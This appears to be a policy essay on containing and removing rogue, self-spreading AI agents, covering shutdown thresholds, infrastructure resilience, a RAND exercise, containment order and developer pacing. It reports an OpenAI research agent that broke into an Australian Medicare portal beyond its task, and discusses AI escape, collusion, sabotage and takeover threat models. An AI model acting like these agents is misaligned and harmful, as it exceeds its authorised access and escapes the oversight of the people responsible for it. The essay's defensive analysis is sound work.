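Suppose the agents would do 100 units of harm and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the shutdown causes 20 units of harm, officials should wait until they are at least 40% sure that the threat is real. If backups reduce the shutdown's harm to 5 units, officials can act once they are 10% sure.

If shutdowns cost less, officials could also act while there are fewer agents. If the expected harm is proportional to the number of agents, a shutdown that costs a quarter as much is worthwhile when the population is a quarter of the size. If the population doubles every three and a half weeks, as in the earlier example, officials could act about seven weeks sooner. The agents would have had less time to spread and would probably be easier to neutralize.

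A lower threshold for shutdowns also means more false alarms. If each shutdown does a quarter of the harm but officials order four times as many, the total harm is unchanged. Officials would then have to show that the additional shutdowns had stopped real outbreaks. Resilience still helps even if they judge badly, because a hospital that can work offline is protected whether agents or the government cut its connection.

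### Communications, food, medicine and utilities

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices, according to Gulf News. The outage showed how many organisations depend on just a few suppliers. The internet and the power grid kept working throughout, so a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown would probably be much worse.

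The failure came from software that organisations had installed to protect themselves, so hardening can reduce resilience if everyone buys the same product. If five hospitals share a supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is a 1% chance that all five fail together. If each uses a different supplier with the same failure rate, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one hospital fails rises to about 5%, but the chance that all five fail is negligible, so patients can go to another hospital. However, using more suppliers makes removal harder, because authorities have more companies to contact when they want to switch something off.

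Communications have to come first, because people need them to organise everything else. People would have to agree beforehand on radio frequencies, meeting places and ways to prove their identity, since an agent might imitate an official's voice or messages. A paper copy of the plan would also help, because one stored online may be unavailable in an emergency.

Food supply depends on digital systems for ordering, transport and payment, and Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without them could cause severe shortages. He considers food the easiest area to start with because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no country has acted on that research. He also lists medicines and natural gas in winter as concerns but doesn't work out what preparations they need. A hospital with ten days' supply of a drug would run out during a 21-day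 shutdown without deliveries, so emergency stocks have to last as long as neutralization is likely to take. Suppliers also need a way to process orders and payments offline.

Gruetzemacher suggests that every large power generation and distribution system should have a physical emergency shutdown that people control and that no intruder can bypass over a network. Two people would have to authorise a restart in person. The shutdown would make it easier to cut off agents, but to keep water running and homes warm, utilities also need manual controls and employees who know how to use them. Gruetzemacher warns that people may gradually lose such skills as they come to rely on AI. A utility could check whether its employees still have them by operating part of its system manually for a day every year.

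### Who can order a shutdown

Even a well-prepared country needs someone with the legal authority to order a shutdown and companies that are obliged to carry it out. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers can be introduced now with little political difficulty because they resemble existing safety systems. Stronger measures would need national-security authorisation. For the most extreme cases, he raises the possibility of standing instructions that take effect if officials cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure.

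Standing instructions would save time, but they could turn an ordinary communications failure into a disastrous shutdown. Governments could also abuse the power to disconnect people, for example to silence critics. A sensible law would therefore specify what evidence a shutdown order requires, which services are exempt and when the order expires. It should also specify who confirms that the agents have been neutralized, because otherwise the restrictions might end too early or never.

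A national law could not reach agents in other countries. They could return once the country reconnected, unless its neighbours had also acted or it had repaired the weaknesses that let the agents in. Gruetzemacher names international coordination as one of the largest gaps in his framework.

### RAND's simulated attack by rogue agents

RAND has tested how people with government experience might react to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack,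 were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for further aggression, possibly around Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once. The participants also found some measures that made sense in either case, including hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. As with smaller incidents, repairs are easier to choose when it is unclear who is responsible, because they help against any attacker.

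In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to disconnect them safely or what the wider effects would be. They were also unsure how to coordinate with the companies that make and operate the equipment, some of which are abroad. Some suggested building shutdown switches into the machines, but participants in two runs discussed the risks to security and civil rights. All the groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, and a channel to China for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate system they could trust.

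Participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the response.

The exercise shows which capabilities participants believed were missing, but not whether those capabilities would have worked. The scenario also made the agents so widespread that participants were almost certain to look for drastic measures. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts. Vermeer is one of the report's four authors, so its findings are not independent of his other work. Still, it is informative that groups with such different experience had similar doubts about ordering a shutdown. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may have some of the missing capabilities, which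 would better test whether those capabilities help.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A much smaller incident in 2026 tested real institutions. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

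The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The dates below are in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
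| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies learn of the breach | 92 |

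Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. It adds that staff checked the inbox, which often received hoaxes, only once a day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and notes that researchers normally use the inbox to report possible weaknesses. OpenAI did not contact anyone more senior.

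For the first 54 days, neither organisation appears to have known about the breach. OpenAI then took 29 days to report it, and the report took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A rogue population that doubled every three and a half weeks would grow more than 13-fold over all 92 days, but by only about 30% in nine. Checking the inbox more often would have helped much less than detecting the breach sooner. But nine days could be far too long if the agents can replicate in an hour.

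Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. The company had also been slow to notice the Hugging Face attack, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

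Services Australia had been slow to report problems before any AI agent was involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. It reported 117 of them (71%) 50 or more days after learning of the breach. The Australian National Audit Office published these findings in *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025), about six months before the AI agent entered the portal. The audit office says the agency holds data on about 27.5 million people.

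The audit shows that slow reporting was a known weakness at the agency. It doesn't prove that the same failing caused both delays, because reporting a personal data breach to a regulator is a different task from responding to an outsider's warning. Replacing OpenAI's agent with a better-behaved one would have prevented this breach but would not have made the agency any faster at dealing with the next one.

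The breach was also an easy test. The agent did not spread, OpenAI could switch it off, and the company eventually described the weakness. Officials facing a population of rogue agents would probably have less information and would have to decide whether to disconnect services that people need.

### Whether resilience is politically easier than the alternatives

Gruetzemacher argues that building resilience is politically feasible and can begin immediately, whereas slowing AI development is contentious and aligning AI with human values remains technically uncertain. The argument has some force because backup power and food stocks also help after storms and ordinary cyberattacks, which gives people who don't worry about rogue AI reasons to support them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* similarly argues that defences that could stop a superintelligent system from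 doing harm would also protect against a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company trying to seize power with such a system.

But a measure can have broad support and still not happen. Gruetzemacher gives food as an example of the easiest place to start, yet he says governments have ignored the research on it. He is also unsure how good existing plans for national emergencies are. In Australia, slow reporting remained a problem even though dealing with it required no new technology or international agreement.

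Some evidence on expert opinion also points the other way. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes an early 2025 study in which 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of measures. The experts had limited optimism about the feasibility and desirability of most measures, and became more sceptical over the study's three rounds. The sample was small and the study did not assess resilience as such, so this is only a reason for caution.

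The claim is probably true of cheap measures that one organisation can take alone, such as keeping paper copies of emergency contacts or writing a procedure for working offline. It is much less certain for national food reserves or spare power equipment, which cost a lot and may go unused for decades. Crises can change what is politically possible. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for AI safety legislation planned for 2027. But a government that relies on a crisis to create political support would face the first one unprepared.

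A better test would track what governments do over several years. It could measure how much they spend on resilience, how many days hospitals and utilities can work without a network, and whether governments repeat their drills after public attention fades. If spending on resilience grew no faster than restrictions on AI development, the claim that resilience is easier would look doubtful.

### Whether resilience would deter a rogue AI

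Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience could deter an AI system from trying to take control. If people can survive a shutdown, the threat to order one is more credible to the system, and its attempt is less likely to succeed. Nobody has shown this deterrent effect in practice.

The argument requires a system that plans ahead, knows about the preparations and has something to lose. Suppose such a system would gain 100 units from success and lose 25 from failure. If q is its chance of success, it gains on average from an attempt when 100q > 25(1 − q), that is, when q is above 20%. Preparations that reduce q from 30% to 10% would deter it.

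The result changes if the system expects its developer to replace it soon anyway. It then has little to lose by failing, and even a 1% chance of success may be worth trying for. Gruetzemacher recognises that such systems may take significant risks. Preparations could even lead the system to act earlier, before they are complete, or to attack the backups first. A simple population of agents that only looks for more servers would probably not be deterred, since it has no plan for taking control.

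Deterrence between countries is only loosely comparable to dealing with a rogue AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to argue that a more resilient AI industry could help the United States deter AI-fuelled conflict. Governments know a good deal about what rival governments value and can negotiate with them, but they may not know a rogue AI's aims or how to contact it. Participants in RAND's exercise faced this problem because the agents never communicated with them.

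Researchers could partly test whether resilience deters models from escaping human control by giving them a simulated opportunity to escape and varying what they are told about people's ability to survive a shutdown. Fewer attempts when models were told that people were well prepared would be some evidence of deterrence, provided that the models did not realise it was a test. Even if the experiment found no effect, resilience could still be worth paying for because it would reduce the harm from a shutdown and allow officials to order one sooner.

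## Deciding the order of action

When rogue agents have broken into other people's computers, a sensible order for defenders is to contain the agents, find the entry point, close it, remove the agents, verify that they are gone, reconnect in stages and repair the damage. Nobody has tried this order on a real rogue population, so the case for it is based on the population model and past malware takedowns.

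### Preparing before an incident

Work on hardening and resilience should begin before there is a rogue agent to remove, because it can take months. A few smaller preparations save a lot of time later. An organisation should decide who may disconnect a service at night without asking anyone, list each credential and the company that can cancel it, and keep logs and clean copies of its systems where an intruder cannot alter them.

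Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out where their own control ends. Beyond that point an organisation depends on others, so it needs a named contact at each cloud company and model developer it uses. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### The order during an incident

Containment comes first because the agents can otherwise spread during the later steps. It usually means blocking outgoing connections from the affected machines but leaving the machines on so that investigators can copy their memory.

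Investigators should then look for the entry point before cleaning any machines, since cleaning may delete the traces of how the agents got in. They should also set a deadline. If they have found nothing after a day or two, closing every plausible opening is safer than continuing to search.

Closing the entry point before removing the agents avoids repeated work. Researchers estimated a 21% reinfection rate for KV-botnet. If agents retook cleaned machines at that rate, a team with 500 machines would need about 633 cleanings before all of them stayed clean. Closing the entry point includes replacing all credentials stored on the affected machines, because the agents may have copied them.

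Once the team has removed the agents, somebody else should verify the result, since the team is likely to miss the same hiding places twice. Reconnecting the machines in stages provides a further test. Suppose 2% of the cleaned machines still contain an agent that would become active once connected. A first batch of 50 machines has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 150 has a 95% chance. If nothing happens for a week or so, the defenders can reconnect the rest with more confidence, although an agent could wait longer before acting.

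Repairing other damage, such as altered records, can usually wait until the end. Defenders who start earlier may have to do it twice if the agents come back.

### When to change the order

If agents are interfering with hospital equipment or a water plant, defenders should remove them immediately, even if this destroys evidence and leaves the entry point open. A developer whose own agents misbehave can also stop them at once, because it already has records of what they did.

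Defenders should sometimes delay a patch. If agents share discoveries, one that notices a machine has become harder to enter may warn the others, which could then hide or move. It is then better to prepare the patch quietly and install it everywhere at the moment of the cut-off. How long defenders can safely wait depends on how fast the agent population grows. A one-day delay adds about 3% to a population that doubles every three and a half weeks, but 100% to one that doubles every day.

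Victims who cannot reach the machines running the agents should immediately fix the weaknesses in their own systems and report what they find. If disconnecting a service would endanger people who rely on it, defenders may have to restrict its connections and monitor them closely until a backup is ready.

### Comparison with the NIST sequence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to handling computer security incidents. Gruetzemacher summarises the phases in the 2012 edition, since revised, as preparation, then detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, and finally post-incident activity.

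The order proposed here is mostly the same as NIST's, but it makes closing the entry point a separate step before removal, because agents may retake an open machine within hours. It also requires independent verification before a machine is reconnected. Part of NIST's last phase, in which an organisation learns from the incident, should happen earlier. If the same agents are attacking hundreds of organisations, the first to find the entry point should tell the others during containment.

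In Gruetzemacher's sequence, officials verify that the incident is real after it is detected and before the response begins. He adds that the response should still work if detection and verification go badly, because some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. This is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a connection.

### A case with 1,000 agents

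Suppose a hosting company finds unknown agents on its servers, and investigators estimate that about 1,000 are running across many companies. Of these, 600 use stolen keys to run a closed model on its developer's servers, and their controlling programs are on 300 hijacked servers. The other 400 run an open-weight model on 200 hijacked servers. The agents entered all 500 hijacked servers through the same flaw, which has a fix. Each day the population gains 15 agents for every 100 and loses 5, so it doubles about once a week.

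On the first day, the developer can cancel the stolen keys immediately or wait six hours until the hosting companies are ready to block connections. Waiting lets the population grow to about 1,024. But if canceling early would prompt a fifth of the 400 other agents to move, 80 would get away, so waiting is better. If the population doubled every hour, it would grow 64-fold in six hours, so the developer should act at once.

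Suppose the joint cut-off stops the 600 agents that use stolen keys and isolates 300 of the others, leaving 100 active. Defenders have contained the 600 but not yet neutralized them, because the agents' programs and notes are still on the hijacked servers and the agents could resume with a new key.

During the first week, owners install the fix and replace credentials, and then cleaning teams rebuild the servers. If the fix reaches two-thirds of the machines that the agents could otherwise enter, the number of new agents each day falls from 15 to 5 per 100 active agents. If a wider search also raises the number lost each day from 5 to 20 per 100, the number of active agents shrinks by 15% a day, from 100 to about 32 in a week and to one after about 28 days.

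By the third month, owners have reconnected a first batch of 150 servers and are deciding whether to reconnect the other 350. They need to know whether the removal has lasted. Emotet was gone for more than nine months before it returned, so some monitoring should continue for at least a year even if the results are good.

| Time | Who acts | Decision | Number to watch | Result that should change the plan |
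|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Model developer | When to cancel the stolen keys | Agents that resume with new keys | More than 30 of the 600 resume within a day: find out where they get keys |
| First day | Hosting companies | Whether to block connections or cut the power | Agents still active | Agents endanger people: cut the power at once |
| First week | Software supplier and server owners | Which machines to fix first | Share of vulnerable machines with the fix | Agents enter a fixed machine: look for a second entry point |
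| First week | Cleaning teams | Which fixed servers to rebuild | Daily additions and losses | Additions exceed losses for three days: ask for wider network blocks |
| Third month | Server owners and an independent tester | Whether to reconnect the remaining servers | Break-ins on the first batch | The same agents return: disconnect the batch and investigate again |
| Third month | National cyber agency | Whether to reduce the search | Break-ins on decoys that still have the flaw | Other intruders take over: move staff from removal to repair |

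After a promising first day, removal alone would either fail or work slowly. If the search ended and nobody installed the fix, the 100 remaining agents would grow by 10% a day and number 1,000 again after 24 days. If the search continued and kept losses at 20 per 100, the population would shrink by only 5% a day and take about three months to fall to one agent. Either way, the servers would still be open to anyone else who knew about the flaw.

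Hardening alone would also succeed early on, because cancelling a stolen key repairs a weakness and stops the agents that depend on it. But the 400 agents on hijacked hardware would keep running. If the fix reached two-thirds of the machines, additions and losses would both be 5 per 100, so the number of agents would stay at 400 indefinitely. Even if the fix reached every machine, these agents would run for about 8,000 agent-days in total before dying out, compared with about 670 for the 100 active agents under the combined plan.

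In this example, repairing too few machines delays removal more than letting extra agents escape the cut-off on the first day. If 250 agents escaped instead of 100, the combined plan would take 34 days to reduce them to one. If 100 escaped but the fix reached only a third of the machines, it would take about 44 days.

### Stopping rogue agents at their source

Keeping an invasive species out, for example by inspecting cargo, is often the cheapest way to deal with it. The equivalent for AI is to prevent agents from escaping and models from being stolen while a developer still controls them. This does nothing about models whose weights are already public.

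Anthropic has described several such measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others.

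The 18,000 issues are hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, which suggests that developers who have not looked may have a similar backlog. Writing its own software should protect Anthropic from flaws like the one in OpenAI's package store, but fewer outsiders will check the new code.

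Restricted clusters protect mainly against thieves. Anthropic is also trying to make its models less likely to break out by improving its training environments and, before it adopts a major new training method, checking whether people can still monitor the model. This work may do more than restricted clusters to prevent escapes, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the probing that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Neither approach stops customers from leaking their keys, which is how 600 of the agents in the example got their model.

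### Limits on how many agents run at once

*Ecology of AI Agents* proposes limiting how many agents a developer runs at once, which Crawley and Tanaka call population pacing. The developer would increase the number gradually, measure how well groups of each size can hack or copy themselves out, estimate the critical population size, and stay below it. The developer would also have to estimate how many new agents the captured computers could support and how quickly defenders would shut them down.

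Developers already test groups of agents for problems other than population growth. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded or sabotaged one another. According to Crawley and Tanaka, such tests use a fixed number of agents, so they cannot show whether a population would grow.

Any limit would need revising with each new model. In the example with a critical size of 463, suppose the next model raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 12%. The critical size would fall to about 244, so a limit of 400 would no longer be safe. A limit for each customer would not be enough. If 20 customers each ran 400 agents and the agents found a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did through public websites, they could act as a group of 8,000.

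Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues for a much stricter rule in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He wants governments to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents. At ten agents per person, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on a mathematics problem would have needed 1,000 supervisors. Davenport bases his limit on a judgment about human attention, so it would apply even if large groups were no better at hacking than small ones.

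In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their advantage on harder problems diminishes quickly and may disappear. If hacking follows this pattern, the critical size could be very large, or a population that shrinks when small might be unable to grow at any size. But Naam has limited data and is writing about intelligence in general. Speed alone also helps a rogue population, because defenders have less time to interrupt a shorter hacking attempt.

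Developers have a commercial reason to resist a limit. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that using more agents may become a new way to turn computing power into better results. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have adopted population pacing. Asking developers only to do the testing would be a smaller request, and the results would show whether a limit is necessary.

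### Slower development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of the models themselves. He argues that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Under his three-step plan, leading companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Companies would continue to train new models.

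Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently as agents and researchers had little to study. He now expects that an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A delay would also give defenders elsewhere more time. If owners patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, as in an earlier example, they would patch about 62% of them during a six-week delay. But this works only if they know about the flaws and no other developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

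By December, both companies had paused or delayed some of their work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, but it still announced two new models on 9 November.

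Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Sambad English describes this as an experiment and says Amodei wants such waits to last 60 to 90 days at first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI-driven AI development, risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators.

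OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass certain levels of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity does not reflect the size of a rogue population, because it stays the same whether a developer runs 16 copies of a model or 10,000. A developer could therefore delay its next model and still exceed the critical population size by running more agents on the current one.

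The most common objection is that a cautious developer loses ground to its rivals. According to Mathur, Amodei said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If every American developer waited six weeks and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would lose about 12% to 23% of that lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's answer is shared standards, because it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules.

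Others doubt that the companies will restrain themselves for long. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that calls for pacing could become a performance, since AI companies still have considerable power to define the risks and set the terms on which outsiders examine them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its abandoned promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

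Outside evaluators could help settle this dispute by checking what the companies do, and Anthropic has begun working with them. But thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators do not have the full access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Until the evaluators have that access, outsiders can confirm a delayed training run more easily than the safety work that is supposed to fill the time.

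### Who should pay

Suppose a repair to widely used software costs $100,000 and would save each of 30 companies $10,000. The repair is worth three times its cost, but any company that paid for it alone would lose money, and each would benefit if another paid. The usual remedies are to require the supplier to make the repair, collect a contribution from everyone who benefits, or use public money. Reid and colleagues similarly identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

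It is easier to make someone pay for removing rogue agents when investigators can trace the agents to a developer. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. Amodei also says that liability is not enough by itself, and thezvi agrees on both points.

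Making developers liable for the cost of removing escaped agents would also encourage prevention. A developer with a 2% annual chance of an escape that would cost $100 million to clean up has reason to spend up to $2 million a year to eliminate that risk. It has much less reason if the victims pay. But under a rule based on fault, victims still bear the cost of an escape that happens despite reasonable care. A stricter rule could make the developer pay regardless, although the developer might then have less reason to report an escape that nobody else has noticed.

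In the example with 1,000 agents, it is very unclear who should pay for the cleanup. The developer of the closed model may have done nothing wrong if its customers leaked the keys used by 600 of the agents. The other 400 run on published weights that anyone could have modified, and whoever released those agents may never be found. Owners who left the flaw open share some responsibility, but a large cleanup bill could discourage them from reporting an infection.

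A shared fund could pay for removals of this kind, much as funds in some countries compensate people hit by uninsured drivers. Cloud companies and AI developers could contribute in proportion to the computing power they sell or use, and the fund could recover its costs from anyone investigators find at fault. The fund should also pay to close the entry point on each cleaned machine, because otherwise it may have to pay to clean the same machine again.
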